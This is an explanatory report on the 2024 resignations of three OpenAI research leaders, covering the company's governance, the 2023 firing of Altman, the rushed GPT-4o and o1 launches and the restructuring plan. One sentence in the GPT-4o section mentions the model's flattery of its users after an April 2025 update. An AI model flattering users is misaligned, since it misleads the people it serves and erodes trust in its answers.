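# The September 2024 resignations of Mira Murati, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph from OpenAI

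## OpenAI's structure, its three research leaders and the 2023 firing of Altman

On 25 September 2024 three senior leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that they were leaving. They were Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, the vice president who ran post-training, the stage after a model's main training that makes its answers safer and more helpful. The chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the other two exits a few hours after Murati's, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving* (2024). Altman told staff that the three had decided independently.

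The cause of the resignations remains in dispute because the public and private accounts do not match. All three publicly gave personal reasons. In *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), current and former employees anonymously described rushed launches, quarrels among the leaders and doubts about Murati's loyalty to Altman. There are four competing explanations. The safety explanation is that the three thought OpenAI was neglecting the risks of its models. The power-struggle explanation is that they left because of conflict over authority, trust and resources, and the burnout explanation is that they left because of workload and constant strain. The ordinary-turnover explanation is that they left for rest or new ventures, as senior people at fast-growing firms often do. All four draw on events that began well before September 2024.

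### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab with no products or revenue. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By its own account, donors gave it $137 million in cash, plus computing credits (OpenAI, 2024). By 2019 its leaders had concluded that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than they could hope to raise in donations.

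So they created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, and moved most of the staff into it. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. The nonprofit's board governed it, an arrangement this report calls nonprofit control. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to its Charter (a published statement of principles) came first, even at the expense of their own stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

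The other half of the design was the profit cap, a limit on what investors could earn. OpenAI set it at 100 times the money invested for the first round, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit, and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. By November 2023 it had loosened the rule. According to the article *Non-profit motives*, the cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double it roughly every four years. The same article notes that Microsoft, the largest investor, had a licence only to technology that fell short of AGI, and that the board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

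In May 2023, Altman still defended this design before Congress, listing nonprofit control, the directors' duty to the mission, a board with an independent majority and the profit cap among the features that he said kept OpenAI to its purpose. "The Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors," he testified. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter opposing the company's later restructuring, quoted this testimony. Some employees had joined because of the design. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who resigned in May 2024, wrote in September 2024 that the nonprofit's governance and the profit cap were part of why she came in 2019.

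Investors had reasons to dislike both the cap and nonprofit control. The cap ruled out the very large gain that might justify a very risky and increasingly expensive bet. *Mira Murati's exit sets the stage for OpenAI's reinvention* (Meyer and Goldman, 2024) attributes the growing strain to the cost of training leading models and the returns that backers expected for covering it, when the company was believed to be losing billions of dollars a year. Under nonprofit control, the directors did not answer to investors. OpenAI said in December 2024 that the structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission", and that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity. OpenAI was by then arguing for its plan to end nonprofit control, so this account of what investors wanted supported its own case, but it needed billions more and had little reason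 to invent the complaint.

OpenAI still had its capped-profit structure when the three resigned. It replaced that structure in October 2025 with the arrangement that OpenAI's *Our structure* now describes.

### What the three ran

Murati joined OpenAI in 2018 after working on AI products at Tesla and Leap Motion, and became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships in 2020, according to a profile in *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. In *OpenAI leadership team update* (2022), Altman promoted her to chief technology officer and credited her with bringing those functions together for the release of DALL·E, the company's image generator. By November 2023 she led research, product and safety, according to the board, which was about to make her interim chief executive. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote in *Only one person is left from this iconic photo* (2024) that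 she also ran much of the company's day-to-day business.

That put her between safety teams, which wanted time to test a model, and commercial teams, which wanted it on the market. The anonymous employees who spoke to Kahn and colleagues said Murati was often caught in the middle of these arguments, and that in the past she had sometimes delayed a release at the safety teams' request, over commercial objections. Because of her position, her part in stopping a launch, or failing to stop one, mattered more than McGrew's or Zoph's.

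McGrew was the longest-serving of the three, having joined in January 2017, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit. Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* reproduces all three farewell notes in full, and McGrew's runs from early reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) through the first large language models to ChatGPT. Zoph arrived just before ChatGPT's release in 2022 and built the post-training team from scratch with the OpenAI cofounder John Schulman and others. Post-training normally finishes before a model goes public, so Zoph's team did some of the last research work on a model before its launch.

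The farewell notes also give a fair idea of who reported to whom. Zoph thanked McGrew as "an excellent manager". Murati thanked Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and another cofounder, for trusting her "to lead the technical organization", which very likely included McGrew's research department, though the notes don't include this detail. In his message to staff, Altman announced that six leaders would now report to him, including the new head of research, the chief scientist and the two heads of the applied (product) team. He added that he had spent most of the past year on the non-technical side of the company.

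On this reading, Zoph reported to McGrew, McGrew to Murati and Murati to Altman. Altman's claim that the three decided independently would rule out little beyond a joint walkout. People in a single reporting line share deadlines, disputes and superiors, so they can separately reach the same decision for the same reason. They can also each have their own reason.

### The 2023 firing

On 16 November 2023 four members of the nonprofit's board signed a document dismissing Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The next day OpenAI (2023) published their reason, which was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The statement gave no example. The board named Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as its chairman, and Brockman quit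 the company.

Murati held the post for two days. At a staff meeting on the day of the firing, the other executives said they had learned of the decision when everyone else did, while Murati said the board had told her twelve hours earlier, according to an anonymous source cited by Kahn and colleagues. Some of Altman's supporters thought she should have warned him. They did not yet know that she had complained in writing about his management, or that her concerns had reached the board. At the same meeting, she told employees she would work to bring Altman back.

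The board held to its decision and on Sunday night replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of Twitch, while Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wished to follow them, as The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Employees responded with a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. More than 700 of roughly 770 signed it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Murati's name came first, as Field observed in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (2026), an article based on exhibits and testimony from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another cofounder, brought against OpenAI. Sutskever, who had helped to fire Altman three days earlier, also signed, and later testified that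 he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, Murati gave much the same reason for her own conduct, saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

Altman returned five days after the firing. OpenAI announced a new three-member board, made up of Bret Taylor as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only holdover. It also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat. Murati went back to being chief technology officer. In his message to staff, Altman praised her at length and said he would work with her on the research plan and on safety, so the two were on good terms, at least in public.

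The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI released a summary of their findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board fired Altman because of "a breakdown in trust", not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

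This finding warrants caution because Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI never published the report, as OODA Loop noted in *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). But Toner, who was on the losing side, agrees with its main point. She told the Wall Street Journal within weeks that the firing was about trust and not AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported, and she held to this under oath. In testimony that Ortutay and O'Brien quoted in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026), she described no single cause but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's candour and his resistance to oversight.

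Field reports allegations that Altman lied or left things out about subjects including OpenAI's safety processes, his ownership of the company's startup fund and the release of ChatGPT. A director could therefore lose confidence in Altman partly because of what he said about safety, and still truthfully deny that a dangerous product prompted the vote. The 2024 resignations are ambiguous in the same way, because any quarrel an executive had with Altman might have been about risk, being misled, or both.

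### Who left before September 2024, and why

OpenAI grew from fewer than 800 employees when Altman was fired to close to 1,800 by the autumn of 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. (Meyer and Goldman give at least 3,500, but they counted people who named OpenAI on LinkedIn, a count that can easily include people who are not on the staff. Palazzolo (2026), in *OpenAI*, puts the total at only about 4,500 almost two years later.) On the lower figure, more than half the workforce had arrived after the staff letter. Many of the newcomers worked in product management and sales, and one employee spoke of fewer conversations about research and more about products. This growth gives some support to the ordinary-turnover explanation, since people who joined a research lab of a hundred may not want to run a company of nearly two thousand. It fits the safety explanation about as well if the company's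 concern about risk changed as it grew.

Several well-known people left OpenAI in these months and said publicly that they were leaving over safety.

Sutskever was the first to leave, in May 2024. He had led the work on controlling future AI systems smarter than all humans combined, and although he kept his title after the firing, he never came back to work. He left to start an AI company called Safe Superintelligence. The name reflects his priority on safety, but his vote against Altman had also cost him his board seat and, in practice, his job, so a power struggle explains his exit at least as well as concern about safety does.

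Jan Leike's reasons for leaving were much clearer. He had led the "superalignment" team with Sutskever, and resigned just after him to continue the same work at Anthropic, a rival AI company. In a post on X, he criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety.

Schulman also left for Anthropic, in August. *Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024) reports that after Leike left, Schulman had taken charge of alignment science, the research on making models do what people intend, and had joined a new safety committee. He said he wanted to concentrate on AI safety research and "hands on technical work". He presented this as a preference about his own work, not a criticism of OpenAI. Less prominent researchers were leaving too. Kahn and colleagues reported that nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers had resigned within six months, but didn't say how many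 did so in protest.

On 6 August Brockman announced a leave of absence until the end of the year, which he called his "first time to relax since cofounding OpenAI 9 years ago". Anonymous sources told Kahn and colleagues that Brockman had no fixed area of responsibility, threw himself into other people's projects uninvited and messaged staff at all hours, and that Murati often had to restrain him or calm the teams he had upset. One source said he was "voluntold" to take the leave. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had told him to take time off, while OpenAI maintained that the choice was entirely Brockman's.

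Leike's exit is therefore the best comparison for those of Murati, McGrew and Zoph. It shows that a departing leader could put his name to an accusation that OpenAI neglected safety, so the silence of those who did not means something, though it is hard to say how much. The people who talked to Kahn and colleagues asked for anonymity because they feared breaking nondisclosure clauses in their employment or exit agreements, and Brockman's leave shows that a cheerful public reason can accompany a quarrel behind the scenes.

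## The GPT-4o and o1 launches, May to September 2024

The anonymous complaints about rushed launches concern two models. OpenAI released GPT-4o, which works with text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024. It released o1, which was better than earlier models at reasoning and mathematics, on 12 September, less than two weeks before the resignations. Some OpenAI employees hated the GPT-4o launch. Murati hosted the live webcast that introduced the model, and Zoph appeared in it with her.

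### Nine days to test GPT-4o

The Washington Post published the first account of the GPT-4o tests two months before Murati, McGrew and Zoph resigned, and the Sun Journal republished it. Three people, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, said the safety team had felt pressure to rush its tests to meet a May date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before the testing began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. A representative of the preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, also spoke anonymously. He said a single week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed".

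Seetharaman (2024) gave a harsher account in *The Reason So Many Senior Executives Are Leaving OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal article based on interviews with an unstated number of current and former employees and people close to the company. Executives asked for more thorough safety tests than they had first planned, but allowed only nine days for them. The safety staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results, which were based on incomplete data and indicated that the model was safe enough to release. Kahn and colleagues attribute the nine days and the long hours to one source, but say several people confirmed parts of the Journal's timeline. A second source told them the launch was "unusually chaotic even by OpenAI standards".

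The three outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, so their reports don't count as three independent confirmations. But OpenAI was almost certainly in a hurry. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners" but that the launch had been stressful for its teams, and that it would allow more time in future. Accounts differ on whether the testers finished. The preparedness representative said they did, while the sources in the two later articles said that some results were incomplete or unchecked at launch.

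Safety work on the model also extended beyond the nine days. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), its safety report on the model, more than 100 outside testers probed successive versions from early March to late June. They concentrated on speech, which OpenAI held back when it released the text version in May. The preparedness team had also rehearsed for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. So the nine days were probably the time available for testing the finished model, when an unexpected problem would most disrupt the launch schedule.

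Several sources told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI chose the date to launch before Google, which was due to present new AI features at its developer conference on 14 May, and take attention away from them. The Journal's sources said the same. OpenAI denied it, saying that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. The preparedness representative said he realised in April that time would be tight and warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews test results, that it would have little time to study them. His account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's denial, because OpenAI could have moved the date if it had depended only on readiness.

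The same representative described a safeguard that the later articles leave out. In April, he and the company's leaders, including Murati, agreed on a "fallback plan" under which OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested if the new tests turned up anything alarming. The plan would have let OpenAI keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed its tests, but it depended on finding any problem before 13 May.

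### The persuasion rating

The only specific evidence that OpenAI released a model it should have held back concerns persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four dangers: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, and models acting autonomously. Under this policy, OpenAI rated a model on each danger before and after adding safeguards, and used the second rating to decide whether it could release the model.

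| Persuasion level | What the model's output can match | Rule if the model is at this level after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | OpenAI may release it |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable paper, or a conversation with an ordinary person | OpenAI may release it |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" who could sway elections | OpenAI may develop it further but not release it |
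| Critical | Persuasion strong enough to make almost anyone act against their own interest | OpenAI may neither release it nor develop it further |

Under the policy, the chief executive or a designee made the final decision, which the board could overrule. The Safety Advisory Group could only make recommendations.

OpenAI published GPT-4o's rating on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. Its researchers tested the text version by measuring how much the model's articles and chatbot conversations changed people's political opinions, compared with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive than the professionals overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve cases, which put it just above the threshold for "medium".

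The researchers tested the voice version separately, on more than 3,800 people in American states without a competitive Senate race. The model's audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as clips made by humans, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. OpenAI rated the risk of persuasion by voice "low", along with the other three risks it assessed. Persuasion by text was "medium", and because a model's overall rating was its highest single rating, GPT-4o was "medium" overall, which allowed OpenAI to release it.

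The dispute is about a test done after the launch. A source told Kahn and colleagues that a safety researcher had found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold and had told others it might really be "high". Seetharaman attributes much the same finding to "people familiar with the project" and adds that the team alerted senior executives and worked on a fix. OpenAI did not deny that the later tests gave higher ratings, but said that a flaw in the method had raised the ratings and that it still stood by "medium".

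Both sides agree that there was a worrying result but disagree about whether it was valid. OpenAI doesn't explain the flaw in either article, and the persuasion section of its system card doesn't mention the higher result. Outsiders therefore can't check OpenAI's explanation, but it is plausible. Matching professional writers overall falls far short of swaying a country's elections, and OpenAI called the policy's thresholds "speculative". But the staff had a reason to take the result seriously, because under the policy a "high" rating after safeguards would have meant that GPT-4o should not have been on the market.

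OpenAI also argued that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because a small shift in many people's political opinions would be very hard to notice.

In the framework's worked example of a "high" persuasion score, testers find the problem in a newly trained model, and OpenAI holds the model back until safeguards lower the score to "medium". GPT-4o's high score came after the public had started using the model. Some employees complained to the Journal that with more time they could have dealt with the problem before release. Even if OpenAI is right about the flaw, more time would have let them find it before release. The episode is good evidence that haste weakened the check, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4o was dangerous. The Post reported that many of the employees who objected to the timetable had expected GPT-4o to pass.

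OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer covers persuasion, which the company says doesn't fit its criteria for severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet newer legal duties, favours monitoring for manipulation after release over testing for it beforehand. GPT-4o's flattery of its users is a separate problem that followed an update in April 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, after Murati, McGrew and Zoph had left.

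### Murati between the two sides

Murati's part in the GPT-4o launch is hard to reconcile with the safety explanation. The anonymous source who described the nine days to Kahn and colleagues said that the safety teams pleaded with her for more time and that she told them the timing could not be changed. Her exchange with the safety teams is known only from this source.

Seetharaman reports that Murati had repeatedly delayed other launches, including search and voice, because she thought the products weren't ready. Seetharaman doesn't say how many people described this. The account is consistent with OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o's speech features, which the company said it held back partly to continue its safety work. But "not ready" can mean unreliable as well as unsafe, so the delays show that Murati was willing to resist a deadline, though not necessarily over safety.

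The two accounts can both be true. Murati may have thought the fallback plan gave enough protection, or she may have had no power to move a date chosen to beat Google's. Her reported answer fits the second possibility slightly better, and the framework gave Altman the final decision unless he had delegated it. She may have later resigned over GPT-4o, objecting to a deadline she had enforced herself, but no source says so. The one dispute over safety review that she has described under oath dates from 2023 and involved the deployment safety board, the internal body that reviewed models before release.

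The Journal's account of the following weeks describes disorder more than risk. After Sutskever and Leike resigned in May, Murati and Brockman told Sutskever that the company might collapse without him, and brought cards and letters from employees to his home. Sutskever indicated that he was seriously considering a return, but Brockman then called to withdraw the offer because the executives couldn't settle his role or how he would work with the new chief scientist. Schulman, who left in August, told colleagues that he was frustrated by the internal conflicts, disappointed by the failure to bring Sutskever back and worried that the original mission mattered less than it had. Publicly, he discussed only the work he wanted to do. The Journal's account is second-hand and anonymously sourced, but if it is accurate, at least one senior researcher gave colleagues more reasons for leaving than he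 gave the public.

### The release of o1

By September, OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, had been delayed, competitors had caught up with its existing models, and the company was trying to close a very large funding round. Kahn and colleagues report that Altman pushed to release o1 almost as soon as its training ended, largely to prove to potential investors that OpenAI still led the field. The motive is plausible given the timing, but they attribute this account to one source and don't explain how the source knew what Altman was thinking.

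Most of the rest seems to come from the same source. Many of the teams under Murati thought o1 wasn't ready and that nobody had properly turned it into a product, but they lost the argument. Some staff thought its performance was too inconsistent and that it wasn't safe enough to release. The article's opening says that "many OpenAI staff" had doubts, which makes the claim sound better supported than it is. By contrast, several publications found people who described the rush on GPT-4o, and OpenAI admitted part of it.

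The source also said that Zoph's team was still refining o1 when the article appeared, almost three weeks after the launch. That order of events is unusual and a fairly concrete sign of haste. But OpenAI had released only a smaller version and a less capable "preview", and companies often keep working on a model after releasing a preview, which makes the timing less alarming. The source didn't say whether the unfinished work was meant to make o1 safer or only more helpful, and didn't describe any test that o1 had failed or any threshold it had crossed.

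OpenAI responded with a statement from two members of its board's safety committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency. They said that the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations" and that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely. Their account carries some weight against one anonymous source because they were in a position to know about the tests and spoke on the record, but they were also defending a process they oversaw. In the quoted remarks, they did not address the objections of Murati's teams or Altman's reasons for hurrying, so the launch could have been both rushed and safe.

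It is unclear whether any of this led Murati to resign. Her spokesperson denied that stress from the rush to release models, or trouble managing people, had played any part. The spokesperson said Murati had worked closely with her teams and chose to leave when she was "coming off big wins". The denial addresses the burnout explanation, but it neither rules out nor suggests a disagreement about safety.

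The only evidence about Zoph from a named colleague comes from Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, who wrote on X after the resignations that he and Zoph had had "a fierce conflict about compute for what later became o1". Compute is the processing power used to train and test models, and AI companies never have enough to satisfy every team. Zaremba didn't say who wanted it for what, or who won. His remark offers some support for the power-struggle explanation, because it confirms a serious fight over resources. But the fight took place earlier in o1's development and was with Zaremba, not Altman, and Zaremba didn't connect it to Zoph's departure. The same post recalled a reprimand from McGrew for "doing a jacuzzi with a coworker" and praised the organisation Altman had built, so Zaremba may have been reminiscing more than airing a grievance. Kahn and colleagues report nothing else about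 McGrew's dealings with his staff, and neither they nor Seetharaman say what he thought of either launch.

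## The resignations of 25 September 2024 and the restructuring plan

Murati told Altman on the morning of Wednesday 25 September that she was leaving, and a few hours later she posted her note to staff on X. She wrote that she wanted "to create the time and space to do my own exploration". The note, which Neowin reproduces, contains no criticism of OpenAI. In it, she credited the company with moving safety research "from the theoretical realm into practical applications". She also described o1 as part of a new era, though some of her own teams had reportedly thought it unready. Altman replied on X, thanking her for her support "during all the hard times" and promising to say more about the transition soon.

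Reuters published the first details of OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control the same day, in *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say*. The article mentions Murati's resignation but not McGrew's or Zoph's, so it probably appeared before Altman announced those two, which he did shortly after 5 p.m. Pacific time, according to Business Insider's *Read the note CEO Sam Altman sent to OpenAI staff*.

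McGrew wrote in his own note, "It is time for me to take a break," and called the release of o1 the best possible capstone to his work. He offered to stay for two months to help his successors. His pride in o1 is weak evidence that he didn't object to its launch, since people rarely air such doubts in a farewell note. Zoph called his exit "a personal decision" about the next phase of his career and said it felt like a natural point to look for opportunities elsewhere.

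Altman told staff that the three had made their decisions independently and amicably, and that he was announcing them together because the timing of Murati's made a single handover sensible. He didn't say when he had learned of the other two decisions. By his account, management chose the shared date, so it is poor evidence that the three left for the same reason.

Murati's short notice is harder to explain. According to Altman, she told him that there is never a good time, that a slower exit would have leaked, and that she wanted to go while OpenAI was "in an upswing". Fear of a leak would justify telling few people, but it is a strange reason not to tell the chief executive, who had more to lose from a leak than almost anyone. Either she did not trust Altman with the news or she wanted to leave him no time to argue. Both suggest some strain between them, but neither shows what it was about.

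Altman promoted Mark Chen to senior vice president of research, to lead the department with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman said this had long been the plan for replacing McGrew "someday", though it came sooner than expected. Josh Achiam became head of mission alignment, a new post responsible for keeping the whole company, including its culture, on course for its mission. Matt Knight became chief information security officer. Altman named no new chief technology officer and said he would now spend most of his time on technical and product work.

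The resignations put Altman directly in charge of the research that Murati had run. That fits the power-struggle explanation, but a chief executive would probably have to step in if the chief technology officer left at a few hours' notice, whatever the reason.

### The reported plan and Altman's equity

People familiar with the plan told Reuters that OpenAI meant to turn its main business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would hold a minority stake but no longer control the company. OpenAI would also try to remove the profit cap, and Altman would receive equity for the first time. Lawyers and shareholders were still working out the details, there was no firm timetable, and the nonprofit's nine directors would have to approve any change. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that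 the nonprofit was "core to our mission and will continue to exist", but did not say whether it would keep control.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to raise about $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, Meyer and Goldman reported. It had been valued at $14 billion in 2021.

Altman had previously said that he held no equity because most directors had to have no stake in the company and because he already had enough money. Bloomberg now reported that OpenAI had considered giving him 7%, worth about $10 billion. At a staff meeting on 26 September, he denied that there were plans for a "giant equity stake", according to an anonymous employee cited in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (2024). But he and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the meeting that investors were worried that he had none. Taylor, the board's chair, said the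 directors had discussed whether to give Altman equity, but that "no specific figures have been discussed nor have any decisions been made".

These statements conflict less than they seem to. Taylor confirmed Reuters' report that equity for Altman was under discussion. He spoke only for the board, so others at OpenAI or among its investors may well have had 7% in mind. Altman's denial covered only a "giant" stake and "current plans".

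Employees already knew the outline of the restructuring. On 13 September, Hays (2024) reported in *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company’s non-profit corporate structure will change* that Altman had told a recent company-wide meeting that OpenAI would move away from nonprofit control, probably in 2025. Hays's sources, two people familiar with the exchange, said Altman gave no details of the new structure. Rumours of such a change had circulated for months. At least twelve days before they resigned, Murati, McGrew and Zoph almost certainly knew that Altman intended to end nonprofit control.

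### Whether the plan caused the resignations

The restructuring plan could have led to the resignations either because Murati, McGrew and Zoph objected to it or because the people behind it wanted them to leave.

There is no evidence that Murati, McGrew or Zoph objected to the restructuring. Their farewell notes don't mention it, and the articles published that autumn attribute no complaint about it to them, even anonymously. Other former employees did object in public. Krueger, the policy researcher who had left in May, wrote four days after the resignations that removing the profit cap and nonprofit control "feels like a step in the wrong direction". In April 2025, nine former employees were among more than 30 signatories who asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene (Goldman, 2025). There is no sign that any of the three joined them. As with safety, their silence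 suggests that they agreed but doesn't prove it.

Some current employees told Kahn and colleagues that they were not unhappy about the plan. They hoped for fewer quarrels now that the coworkers they considered too academic, or too worried about safety to release anything, were leaving.

The idea that somebody pushed Murati out has slightly more support. Meyer and Goldman suggested that investors would probably prefer leaders with no links to the 2023 firing, and some employees who spoke to Kahn and colleagues speculated similarly. The motive is believable, but neither article quotes an investor who held this view. It also applies only to Murati, because McGrew and Zoph had no known part in the firing.

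The timing also counts against it. Investors who wanted a steadier company are unlikely to have chosen to lose three research leaders in one day during a funding round. The Information, a technology news site, asked the next morning whether prospective investors had known that the exits were coming. The AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (Hetzner, 2024), wrote that investors "should be asking what is going on".

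Much of the apparent link between the resignations and the restructuring plan comes from Reuters publishing its article on the day of the resignations, though Hays had reported the plan twelve days earlier. A weaker connection is still plausible. OpenAI had a new model out and expected a record valuation, so September was a good time for a senior employee to leave while the company was doing well, and Murati gave Altman roughly that reason. This supports ordinary turnover as an explanation more than protest.

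### Other explanations that autumn

Doubts about Murati's loyalty went back to Altman's firing in 2023. Kahn and colleagues report that some employees believed Altman considered her disloyal, though this was speculation. In March 2024 the New York Times reported that she had written Altman a memo criticising his leadership and taken her concerns to the board, which contributed to its decision to fire him. Through a lawyer, Murati denied approaching the directors to get him fired. She told staff that the directors had contacted her, and that Altman already knew her criticisms because she had given them to him directly. Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* recalled that she also called the story an attempt by the old board to "scapegoat" her.

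The two versions differ over who approached whom. In both, Murati had criticised Altman to the people who then dismissed him, so some lasting distrust would be unsurprising. But she kept working for him for ten months after his return, and for six after the Times article, so distrust alone doesn't explain why she left in September.

Another possible reason for Murati's resignation is her repeated efforts to restrain Brockman or to calm the teams he had upset. The timing fits this explanation poorly, because Brockman had been on leave for seven weeks when she resigned. He was due back at the end of the year, and she may have been unwilling to resume those efforts, but no source reports this.

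Some of the evidence for burnout comes from Altman, who told staff that leadership at OpenAI was "all-consuming" and that it was "relentless to lead a team through it". McGrew's wish for a break after nearly eight years is also consistent with burnout. Murati's spokesperson, however, ruled out both burnout and launch stress for her. The spokesperson told Kahn and colleagues that handling staff conflicts was a normal part of an executive's job and that Murati wanted to turn to "her exploration and whatever comes next".

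A spokesperson's denial is weak evidence by itself, since an executive with future plans has good reason not to seem worn out. But Murati's behaviour soon supported it, because people who resign from exhaustion don't usually start recruiting within three weeks. By mid-October she was trying to recruit OpenAI employees for her next venture, according to Fortune's (2024) summary of a report in The Information, which cited two anonymous sources. She hadn't told the employees whether the jobs would be at a new company or an existing one.

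On 26 September, The Information published the broadest account of the departures, *Behind OpenAI's Staff Churn: Turf Wars, Burnout, Compensation Demands*, by Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati. In *Editor's Pick*, a summary for subscribers, the site's founder, Jessica Lessin (2024), linked the burnout, turf fights and frustration about pay to OpenAI's rapid change from a research lab into a $150 billion company. *Behind OpenAI's Staff Churn* opens in the autumn of 2023, when the old board worried that Altman's habit of setting leaders against each other would drive away important researchers and executives. The directors had questioned Murati and others about how he operated.

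The complaints came from current and former employees and concerned a year of departures. In a newsletter that weekend, Nick Wingfield, The Information's features editor, wrote that most of them amounted to the company being "a real slog" to work for. Neither summary ties a particular grievance to Murati, McGrew or Zoph. The article is good evidence that turf wars, burnout and disputes about pay were common at OpenAI, but it doesn't show which of these, if any, led a particular person to resign. Pay is the least likely to have mattered to the three, as no source that autumn linked any of them to a demand for more money.

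Most employees stayed. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* used public employment records, checked by the firm Live Data Technologies, to track 702 people who had signed the November 2023 letter supporting Altman. Only 41, about 6%, had left by September 2024. The true figure was probably somewhat higher, because people are often slow to update their online profiles, and several prominent critics who left had never signed the letter. Still, resignations were rare among ordinary staff and frequent among leaders and safety researchers. This weakens the ordinary-turnover explanation, at least as Altman gave it when he called leadership changes natural at fast-growing companies.

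### What became of the plan

OpenAI confirmed the main points of Reuters' report in a proposal published on 27 December 2024. Under the proposal, a public benefit corporation would "run and control" OpenAI's operations and business. The nonprofit would receive shares at a price set by independent financial advisers, and would hire its own staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Ordinary shares would replace the capped ones. The proposal did not mention equity for Altman.

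By then the plan had powerful opponents. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had opened a review on 9 October, two weeks after the resignations. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and according to Delaware News (2025), state law has the attorney general represent a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". Meta, a competitor, urged California's attorney general to block the conversion, and Musk was trying to stop it in court. According to an article in The News, the law requires directors of a benefit corporation only to "balance" its mission against profit, which does not guarantee that the mission comes first.

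On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the most contested part of the restructuring, its plan to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2025) said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. Fortune (2025) called it a reversal of course. OpenAI still planned to remove the profit cap. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AGI development, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

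OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

| | Plan as reported, September 2024 | Formal proposal, December 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit loses control | Nonprofit loses control | Nonprofit keeps control |
| Nonprofit's stake | A minority | Size not stated | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
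| Profit cap | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Equity for Altman | Yes, amount unclear | Not mentioned | None as of October 2026 |

The Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion at the time. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. By the end of 2025 the Foundation's shares and warrant together were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

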